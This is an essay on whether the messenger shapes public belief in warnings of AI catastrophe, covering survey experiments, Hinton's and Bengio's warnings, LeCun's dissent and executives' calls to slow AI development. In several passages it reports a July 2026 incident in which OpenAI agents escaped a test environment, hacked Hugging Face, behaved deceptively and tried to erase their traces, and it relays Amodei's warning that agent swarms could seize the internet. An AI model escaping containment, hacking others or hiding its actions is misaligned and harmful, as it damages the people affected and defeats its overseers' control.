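Other work from China suggests that the source of a warning can matter there. PreventionWeb's *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* summarizes two online experiments with 599 residents, who trusted disaster warnings from the government more than warnings from an AI. Matching warnings from both sources increased trust and people's intention to protect themselves. When the warnings conflicted, people tended to follow the one that announced the higher level of danger. If the same held for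 AI catastrophe, disagreement among experts would not necessarily reassure the public. But the results may not carry over, because a flood warning calls for immediate action, and people lose little by heeding it if it proves wrong.

### A scientist against a news article

The largest of these experiments found that the messenger made almost no difference. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) randomly assigned 2,142 US adults, recruited through the paid-survey website Prolific, to one of five groups. One group read nothing. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050. The other two read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Within each pair, the texts were nearly identical, but one credited the claims to scientists and the other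 to a news article.

Participants then answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table gives the average answer of the group that read nothing and how far each other group's average was from it, after adjustment for background differences.

| Question | Read nothing | Favorable text: scientist / news | Unfavorable text: scientist / news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's effect on the environment | 8.5 | +20.4 / +20.7 | −28.4 / −30.4 |
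| AI's effect on humanity | 32.8 | −0.7 / +4.3 | −10.1 / −10.9 |
| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | −2.5 / −6.0 | +7.6 / +3.3 |
| Subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | 6.7 | +14.5 / +16.4 | −4.5 / −8.1 |

On the main question, readers of the favorable and unfavorable texts ended up about 50 points apart, while readers of the scientist and news versions ended up at most 2 points apart. The source made little difference even though, before the experiment, people in the group that read nothing had rated their trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and in information from the news media at 47.

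In the third row, the effects of the two unfavorable texts on support for regulation do not differ significantly. Support rose significantly after the scientist's text and not after the journalist's, but the 4.3-point gap between them is well within what chance would produce in groups of this size. The only significant difference between the messengers that Brodeur and colleagues report is that the scientist's favorable text increased interest in an AI-enabled fridge by 9 points more than the journalist's did. They measured 14 outcomes with two kinds of text, and in 28 comparisons one or two such results would be expected by chance alone. One sentence in their discussion implies that the messenger mattered, but it contradicts their abstract and figures and is probably missing the word "not".

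With about 857 readers per messenger, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations, or roughly 8 points on the main question. For the unfavorable texts alone, which are the closer parallel to a warning, it had about 430 readers per messenger and could reliably detect a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. The experiment would very likely have detected an effect as large as those in the older experiments, but it could have missed a smaller one that might still matter to a campaign reaching millions of people.

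The result fits some earlier work. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Hafner, Elmes and Read varied how knowledgeable and trustworthy the messenger was in a message about home heating. The framing of the message had an effect, but the messenger did not.

There are good reasons to doubt that the finding applies to warnings of extinction. Brodeur and colleagues compared two messengers that were both passing on science, since the news articles reported scientists' findings. Neither messenger had a name or a face, and readers had no obvious reason to think either would profit. Since distrust seems to matter more than prestige, a fairer test for AI warnings would have included a company that sells AI as one of the messengers.

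The claims also differed in kind. A reader can understand "as much electricity as Ireland" without knowing who calculated it. An estimate of the chance that AI will escape human control is a judgement about systems that don't exist yet, so readers have little to go on except the person making it.

On the other hand, this experiment should have made a messenger effect easier to detect, because such effects tend to be strongest among people without an opinion. Few people have firm opinions on what AI does to the environment, and the group that read nothing gave answers close to the middle of the scale. A scientist still had no detectable advantage over a news article, so swapping one respectable source for another probably wouldn't change the effect of a warning about extinction much.

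### Executives' warnings in a dial test

Political consultants have a quicker way of testing what an audience believes, called a dial test. As members of a small audience listen to a script, they turn a dial or move a slider on a screen, up when they like or believe what they hear and down when they don't. Software averages the settings from moment to moment, so the researchers can see which sentences raised or lowered the average. A moderator then usually asks the group about the peaks and dips.

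Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first took place on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August. The scripts began with current worries such as jobs and harm to children, moved to catastrophic risk, and ended with proposals for regulation.

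In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment, hacked other organizations and behaved deceptively. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Most respondents had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that the warning no longer seemed like fearmongering.

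The two rounds can't show that executives make poor messengers, because the names were only one of several things that changed. The second script also acknowledged that the risk sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, which scored much better. People weren't randomly assigned to hear one script or the other, and two weeks of news lay between the rounds. Any of this could explain why the audience cared more about catastrophe in August.

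Even if the scripts had differed only in that one passage, Engagious would have been comparing testimony with an event. Conservatives who were unmoved by three executives might have been just as unmoved by three professors, because they dislike being told to believe something on authority. They might also have believed the executives if an incident had accompanied the warning. To test whether the messenger mattered, Engagious would have had to play everyone the same warning, attributing it to executives for some people and to scientists for others.

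The summary also doesn't give the number of participants or any scores. Focus groups often have about ten members. If these did, each round had about 40 people, and even a randomized comparison between the rounds could have detected only differences of about 0.63 standard deviations or larger. People in a focus group also hear one another's opinions, so ten members of one group provide less information than ten people who answer alone.

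The contrast between liberals and conservatives in the first round is somewhat stronger evidence, because both heard the same script. It suggests that the same names can work with one audience and fail with another. Experiments on party loyalty test this idea more rigorously. The choice of messenger seems less important for campaigners, however, given that respondents in the first round supported six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

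### Hawking, Musk and PewDiePie

The first studies of how warnings of AI catastrophe affect the public used real news items and whichever speakers appeared in them. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to human survival, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands in December 2022. Otto (2023) presents the results in *Paper Summary*. Participants in each survey saw one item and answered the same questions before and after it. The items included videos featuring Elon Musk, the YouTuber PewDiePie and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and articles from American and Dutch newspapers and websites, one of them about a warning by a former Google executive.

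On average, participants' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The researchers also asked people to list the most likely causes of extinction. Depending on the item, 26% to 64% of people ranked AI higher afterward or mentioned it for the first time. With samples of 50, the best and worst of ten equally effective items would typically differ by about 21 percentage points through chance alone. The actual gap was 38 points, so some items very probably worked better than others.

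In the discussion below Otto's post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller noted that the CNN clip about Hawking seemed especially effective. He suggested that this might be because people saw Hawking as a genius and not as politically divisive. Another commenter, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not been especially effective. He added that more than three quarters of the CNN video was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, whom he thought an excellent speaker. The clip may therefore have succeeded because Barrat, who is much less famous than Hawking, spoke well.

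The effects of speaker, text, length, format and publisher are confounded, because each item had its own combination of them and there was only one survey per item. Videos raised awareness more than articles, and the difference was significant. No control group saw an unrelated item or none at all. Some people change their answer when asked the same question twice, so the item may not account for everyone who ranked AI higher. The measure also ignored anyone who became less worried, as another commenter, Vasco Grilo, objected, though the average estimate, which rose, includes them.

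A second set of surveys, from April 2023, shows how confounding can lead to the wrong conclusion. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* tested seven more items on 50 Americans each. After reading an article in *The Economist*, 52% ranked AI higher as a cause of extinction, compared with about 30% for two items from Fox News. More than 80% of participants who saw items from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time* had some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. The Observatory concluded that reputable sources have more impact.

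That may be true, but some results in the same data suggest other explanations. The Fox video raised the average estimate of extinction risk by about 8 points, as much as *The Economist* did. Of the two items from *Time*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, raised the estimate by 11 points, the most of all seven items, and an article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy raised it by about 4, among the least. Trust in the magazine can't explain that difference, though the authors, their arguments or the length of the texts might. Longer articles were associated with larger gains in awareness across the two sets of surveys. If all seven items had been equally effective, chance alone would have put the highest and lowest about 19 points apart on the ranking measure, not far from the actual 22.

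Comparisons between the two sets are no more reliable. Before seeing anything, 12.3% of participants in the second set named AI as a possible cause of extinction, up from 6.9% in the first, perhaps because of ChatGPT. The second set also included no Dutch people. The Observatory, like Brodeur and colleagues, recruited its participants through Prolific, and the researcher Peter Wildeford warned in the comments that the site's American users are unusually liberal and educated.

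*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is more recent but has the same main weakness. It surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. After the event, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 70%. Among people with little knowledge of the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it.

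The pattern resembles that of the older experiments. But the audience had chosen to come, the event had no comparison speaker, and one of the two people who studied it was an author of the book. The study shows that a long event can change newcomers' minds on the day, but not whether the arguments or the speakers changed them.

### Experts reading other experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, about a tenth of those he emailed. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Each received one of four texts at random and rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading it. One text was by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, another was Bill Joy's older essay on the dangers of technology, and the third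 was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *Wired* article on AI that did not mention extinction.

Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, as were the differences between the four texts. Readers rated Russell's text the most plausible and convincing. Field suggests that experts prefer arguments from other experts to alarming scenarios, but like the Observatory, he can't separate the effect of the author from that of the text, because Russell and Aschenbrenner wrote different texts. One reader complained that a text extrapolated "naively from a graph", which is a criticism of the argument rather than its author.

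Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups of that size, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.85 standard deviations. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading makes the test more sensitive, but Field still could not have detected an effect of 0.24, the pooled figure for knowledgeable people who already have an opinion, even if every reader had paid attention to who wrote the text.

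### The missing experiment

Most other research on AI warnings varies the message but not the speaker. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on different themes with 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme, while jobs and children worked best. At the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi varied what people read about AI and found that apocalyptic warnings did not reduce concern about present harms. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, reports a study in which 1,200 Americans read warnings with different emotional appeals. People who found the message more credible also saw more risk, but this correlation may arise because people who already fear AI find such messages easier to believe.

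*Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post by a communications specialist who has worked mostly on climate change, reports that British climate groups have studied whom each part of the public trusts and trained those people to speak. The writer could find no organization that does the same for AI safety.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed American voters statements by five prominent people without saying who made them. The most popular was Pope Leo XIV's call for developers to "cultivate moral discernment", which 60% agreed with. Senator Josh Hawley's charge that AI works against ordinary workers won 44%. Statements in favor of AI from Sam Altman (38%), the White House adviser David Sacks (35%) and the investor Marc Andreessen (32%) did less well. Since voters saw no names, the ranking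 reflects the words. If Toscano and Stone had shown the names to a random half of the sample, the difference between the halves would have been the messenger effect for each person.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) used a version of this design with machine authors. Researchers showed 1,601 people messages about public policies and randomly varied what they were told about the author. The AI label did not make the messages less persuasive, possibly because the messages cited experts. The researchers had asked for two expert sources and an expert quotation in each one, and the message against geoengineering, for example, quoted the climate scientist Alan Robock. A reader who distrusted the supposed author could still trust Robock. In many real warnings about AI, a journalist or campaigner likewise quotes a scientist, which may reduce the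 effect of who is speaking.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. An experiment comparing seven kinds of messenger and a version with no name would need about 790 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups, allowing for the 28 comparisons. The total would be about 6,300 people, roughly as many as Toscano and Stone surveyed. At the 75 cents that Brodeur and colleagues paid each participant, the experiment would cost less than $5,000 before the platform's fees.

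It is hard to find one text that every speaker could plausibly have written, and attributing invented words to a living person is questionable. The statement that many leading figures in AI signed in May 2023 would solve both problems. This single sentence calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, as well as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Researchers could show everyone the same sentence and truthfully name a different signatory to each group.

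## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio: scientists who warn about their own field

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the first two signatories of that sentence, developed many of the methods behind today's AI systems. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, in which a program learns from examples by adjusting the connections in a layered network of simple units. Journalists call all three "godfathers of AI". Hinton and Bengio now say that AI could kill everyone, while LeCun says this is nonsense.

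### How they came to warn

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million, and worked there part-time for a decade. According to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he told Google in March 2023 that he was leaving, and *The New York Times* broke the news on 1 May. He left to speak freely about the risks of AI, as CNN reported, not to criticize Google. Fortune (2023) quotes him calling the company a "proper steward" of the technology. He had signed neither of two open letters about AI that spring because he didn't want to criticize companies publicly while he worked for one.

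AI models had improved faster than Geoffrey Hinton expected, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* (2023). He had also come to think that digital systems can learn in a way people can't match. A thousand copies of one model can each train on different material and then pool the changes to their connections, so every copy gains what the others learned. People pass on knowledge by talking or writing, which is far slower.

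Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, changed his mind in the same months. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That August he explained the change in an essay on his website, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had known the arguments for years without taking them to heart, because human-level AI had seemed decades or even centuries away and researchers like to believe their work does good. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he cut his estimate to between five and 20 years. Accepting the danger was hard, he wrote, because it meant questioning the value of his own work.

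Hinton became much better known in October 2024, when he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for their work on neural networks. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that some 30 countries back, and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI systems without goals of their own. Later that year both men signed a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

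### What the 10% refers to

The public usually hears Hinton's warning as a percentage. On 9 September 2026 the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked him about an Anthropic researcher's claim that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes his reply that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". He sounds less sure in the longer extract in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, where he says it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%, but also that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

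Reports differ on which event Hinton's figures refer to. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, October 2025) gives his estimate as a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) applies the same range to societal collapse, which people could survive. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* uses it for the risk of "catastrophic harm", which could be milder still.

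If the danger were the same in every decade, a 10–20% chance over 30 years would be about 3.5–7% per decade, so a 10% chance within one decade would be a considerable increase. It is doubtful that Hinton meant to raise his estimate, since he has called such figures a "wild guess" and a "gut feeling". He told *The Guardian* that autumn that the point of giving numbers was to convey a serious risk. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reports that he compared the risk to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board.

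### Why people might believe them

Hinton and Bengio are experts on neural networks. SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) notes that Hinton helped popularize backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each connection in a network, in a 1986 paper. Their expertise helps them explain how such systems learn and why the people who build them can't fully explain what the systems do. It helps less in judging whether a very capable system would resist its makers, and little in predicting how governments would react. Hinton also left Google in 2023, so he sees the newest systems later than people who work at AI companies.

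Both men also speak against their life's work, which may make them persuasive in the way that Walster's criminal was. But Hinton gave up less by leaving Google than it might seem. He was 75 and had sold the company his own business ten years earlier. Aktuálně.cz's *Putin by neváhal. Nobelista varuje před "docela děsivými" riziky umělé inteligence* describes his worries about safety as only one of his reasons for leaving. Plenty of people in his position would have retired in 2023 whatever they thought about AI, so his departure alone is weak evidence of his concern. His statements after he was free to speak are stronger evidence.

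Hinton does not quite repudiate his work. In 2023 he said that part of him regretted it, but that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it. In a BBC interview reported in the Indian Express article *'They will wipe us out'*, he said it made him "very sad" to have spent his life on something now so dangerous, but that he didn't regret his role and would make the same decisions again. A cynic could add that the warning flatters him, because saying his invention could end the world implies that it is important.

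Bengio had more to lose in 2023, as he was 59 and running a large laboratory. Today he also has something to gain, because LawZero began with about $30 million from donors, several of whom were already worried about AI. But money is a weak explanation for his views, because AI companies would have paid him far more to stay quiet. By early 2026 he was telling interviewers that LawZero's approach had made him much more optimistic, so if he has a bias now, it may be towards believing his own project will work.

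Hinton and Bengio's public change of mind suggests that strong evidence moved them, because experts seldom admit they were wrong about their own specialty. It also shows that both men misjudged how fast their field was moving, which is a reason for caution about their current timelines.

Hinton has pointed out a possible bias in his own judgment. In a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he conceded that many experts are more positive than he is and said the difference depends largely on temperament. He said that if you ask people how likely it is that someone in their family will fall seriously ill or get hit by a car, an optimist will say 5%, a pessimist will say it is certain, and a mildly depressed person will say about 40% and usually be right. He described himself as mildly depressed. This temperament may have skewed his estimate, even though he is open about it.

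### The radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a business conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*, AI is used in nearly every area of radiology and there is still a shortage of radiologists. Hospitals that took his advice would now be worse off. Hinton has since admitted that he put too much weight on image analysis, which is only one part of the job.

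Jensen Huang of Nvidia uses this forecast to attack Hinton's 10%. *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, quotes Huang as saying that Hinton predicted radiologists would be completely replaced within five years and told medical schools to stop admitting students at once. This overstates what Hinton said, but the criticism doesn't depend on the exaggeration. Hinton predicted the future of a profession from what a program could soon do with a scan. He overlooked the rest of the radiologist's work and the possibility that faster reading would lead hospitals to treat more patients.

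A forecast of extinction may skip steps in the same way. Whether people lose control of AI that is smarter than they are depends on decisions by engineers, regulators and customers, about which Hinton has no special knowledge. In September 2026 he gave Congress a deadline to act, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". This is the warning most open to the objection, because it predicts what institutions will do as well as what machines will do. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* reports that he told *The Guardian* soon afterward, "My gut is that we're still in control".

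One bad forecast is too little to establish Hinton's track record, although Huang calls the record of AI "doomers" in general "literally horrible". Hinton overestimated how fast AI would change one profession, but he underestimated how fast it would improve overall. TechRadar quotes him saying that ten years ago he didn't believe AI would get as far as it has. These errors don't suggest that he always exaggerates.

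Hinton's 10% forecast will be much harder to judge than his prediction about radiologists. He was nearly certain about the radiologists, so being wrong counts heavily against him. If AI has killed nobody by 2036, he will have given a 90% probability to what happened, and hardly anyone could say that he was wrong.

### Prizes and the authority they lend

Huang also objects to the authority given to the 10% figure. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said on a *New York Times* podcast, according to Scribner. He is right, and Hinton more or less agrees. Hinton's Nobel Prize recognized his research on neural networks, not his judgement about the future of humanity, and no tested model or body of data supports the estimate. Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* reports that Huang put the chance of extinction by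 2030 at 0%, and he offered no model for that either. Hinton has pointed out that Huang wants to sell more chips.

A number spreads more easily than its caveats. In a new documentary, Hinton says that his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use that reputation to the full for this cause, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*.

Hinton also speaks on subjects further from his research. He wants an agency like the one that approves medicines in the United States, which would require companies to prove that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* gives the details. A lawyer or a drug regulator would know more about this kind of regulation. He has also called Donald Trump a "corrupt, senile felon", and he told *The Guardian* that Mark Zuckerberg,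 Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks and don't care. Republicans who hear the remark about Trump may also discount what he says about neural networks, although it doesn't change his expertise there.

### Yann LeCun disagrees

LeCun has the same award and much the same background. He was a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton in Toronto, and Bengio later worked with him at Bell Labs. In 2024 LeCun told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argues that language models such as ChatGPT don't understand the physical world and won't reach human-level intelligence however large they become. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He expects engineers to set machines' objectives and limits on how to pursue them, and to make the machines safe as they develop them, as they did with aircraft.

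Hinton answers the argument about domination by saying that a system with a demanding task may develop subgoals nobody gave it, such as getting more power, more energy for its chips or more copies of itself, because these would help it do the task. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test of their abilities and tried to erase the traces. This fits Hinton's view better than LeCun's, because the agents took steps their makers had not approved. It is much weaker evidence that people would be unable to stop such a system, since people did stop these agents.

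LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025, and strict rules on AI would have cost the company money. He left to found AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models, so he now profits if investors share his view that language models are a dead end. But he held that view before he founded the company, and researchers without such a stake have similar doubts. Attack of the Fanboy lists Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus among those who don't think today's neural networks show that uncontrollable superintelligence is imminent.

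### Reasoning when decorated experts disagree

The Turing Award can't help a listener to choose between three people who share it. Counting heads gives two against one, and the likelihood ratio shows how little that is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laureate would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it is not, and would otherwise dismiss it. If the three of them made up their minds independently, then

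likelihood ratio = (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 2.3

and a listener who started at 10% should end at about 20%. But Hinton and Bengio changed their minds within months of each other and in response to the same products. If their two warnings are really one, the ratio is 0.24 / 0.21, or about 1.1, and the listener should end at about 11%.

Averaging the experts' estimates can mislead. Hinton said in 2024 that his personal estimate was above 50% and that he gave 10–20% to allow for colleagues who thought the risk lower. Anyone who averages his 10–20% figure with LeCun's therefore counts the skeptics twice. The result also depends on the method of averaging. If two experts say 10% and a third says 0.01%, the ordinary average is 6.7%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. Multiplying the three odds together and taking the cube root gives a probability of about 1.1%.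 This method gives more influence to whoever is most certain, so a listener who uses it needs to be sure that the skeptic has good grounds for that certainty.

Three laureates are also a small sample. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5%. Only about 15% of those invited replied, so people interested in the question may be overrepresented. The conclusions of smaller panels depend heavily on who chooses the members. Three of the five experts in Snoswell and colleagues' article said that AI does not pose an existential risk. When Senator Bernie Sanders brought together four researchers at the Capitol in April 2026, all four agreed that Hinton's 10–20% estimate was not overstated, according to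 Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

Listeners can judge these warnings better by asking what the experts disagree about. Hinton and LeCun differ on how soon AI will match people and on whether capable systems will pursue aims that nobody gave them. Evidence on both questions will come well before anyone can settle whether AI will cause extinction. Listeners can watch whether language models stall, as LeCun predicts, and whether agents keep breaking rules as their makers improve the safeguards.

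Some decisions don't depend on who is right. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, said after hearing Hinton that even a 1% chance would be reason to take the danger seriously. Most people who accept that figure would do something about it. But a 10% risk would justify much larger sacrifices than a 0.1% risk. Slowing AI down could delay medical advances, and Huang argues that frightening forecasts already do harm by putting young people off college. The disagreement among the laureates therefore matters most for proposals that require the largest sacrifices.

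### Reception by the public and by Congress

It is unclear how many people would recognize Hinton's or Bengio's name. The polls that rate individuals have asked about executives, and those on scientists have asked about AI scientists as a group. Americans trust AI scientists less than they trust climate scientists. Headline writers nearly always introduce Hinton as the "Godfather of AI", which suggests that they don't expect readers to know who he is.

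Within weeks, Hinton's 10% estimate from the BBC interview had appeared in Indian, Turkish and Chinese news reports, among others. The Turkish report, TRT Haber's *ABD'li Senatör Sanders*, describes Hinton as accepting estimates of more than 10%. Derbyshire had asked about "greater than 10%", but Hinton answered with 10%.

Politicians have cited both scientists as authorities. In August 2026 Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to stop developing AI. He cited Bengio, "the most cited living scientist", as saying that recent hacking incidents should be a wake-up call (Libertatea's *„Opriți dezvoltarea AI. Nu este prea târziu să evităm dezastrul!* carries the letter in Romanian). The following month he based an argument on Hinton's 10% estimate, and asked what would happen if the true figure were 5% or 3%.

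On 16 September Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors at Sanders's invitation. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, had announced the event as bipartisan, with the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack, as the other speakers. SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a South Korean report based largely on NBC News, says that Sanders had invited both parties, but nearly everyone who came was a Democrat, and Kennedy was the only Republican. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, said afterwards that only the last few minutes remained to control AI agents in any meaningful way.

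The briefing was not a formal hearing, as Fourlis (2026) points out in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, so there is no transcript or sworn testimony. The public has only what those present chose to tell reporters. Hinton said that AI had begun to design better AI and that "we need to slow down", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl".

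It is hard to credit Hinton with any change in the law. Leaders of both parties had reopened talks on AI regulation, and two House members, a Democrat and a Republican, had proposed a "kill switch" bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. SBS attributes both to the Hugging Face attack. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass a separate kill switch bill quickly, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. Hinton's briefing gave already worried senators a Nobel laureate to quote, but most Republicans never heard him.

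## Company heads who warn about their own products

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, have all warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and all four are still building it. As heads of AI companies, they see models months before the public does, while Hinton has had to judge the newest systems from outside since he left Google. But they also have more money at stake than he does in whether people believe them.

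### From the 2023 statement to a call to slow down

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. The non-profit Center for AI Safety organized the statement and published it with more than 350 signatures, according to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called it a "coming out" for industry leaders, because many people in the field had voiced such fears only in private. In March, the same month he registered xAI, Musk had signed the letter asking for a six-month pause.

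The statement called the risk of extinction a priority but did not say who should do what about it, so executives could sign it without committing to anything. Altman had been blunter earlier that year, when he said the bad case was "lights out for all of us", according to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*.

By 2026 the warnings had become longer and more specific. In a 38-page essay in January, Amodei warned of civilization-level damage from superhuman AI unless governments acted quickly (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and told a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

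On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow how fast it makes models more capable. He wrote that AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since about the summer, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He also feared that more capable agents would repeat the Hugging Face attack. Within six to 12 months, he wrote, a swarm of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be an economic disaster rather than an extinction, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing.

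His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
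3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including on how to verify it.

Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones might go wrong.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* lists Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as other supporters. These endorsements did not cover the whole plan. Altman wrote on Sunday that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to start work. Musk announced no change at his own companies, and the same day he said he was "highly confident" that SpaceX would launch AI servers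 into space next year, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15%*.

AI shares fell on Monday. Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports losses of 3% for Nvidia, 4% for AMD, 6% for Intel and 11% for SoftBank, a Japanese group that owns part of OpenAI. Some software companies, including Adobe and Workday, gained. International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors* explains that slower progress might protect them from AI that can do what their products do. Investors evidently thought a slowdown was possible and would hurt chipmakers, although Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that even a pause in developing new models would only slightly reduce growth.

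### Danger as advertising

Many people doubt that these executives mean what they say, and a common suspicion is that talk of danger sells the product. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in the Fortune commentary *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction help OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares, "intentional or not". Both companies hope to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Serazio reasons that investors will pay that much only for an exceptionally powerful technology, and that a technology that could kill everyone must be exceptionally powerful.

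Critics of the 2023 statement accused the companies of knowingly hyping their products. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's current harms, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" and said they were bluffing, but he also told PopSci that most of them meant well.

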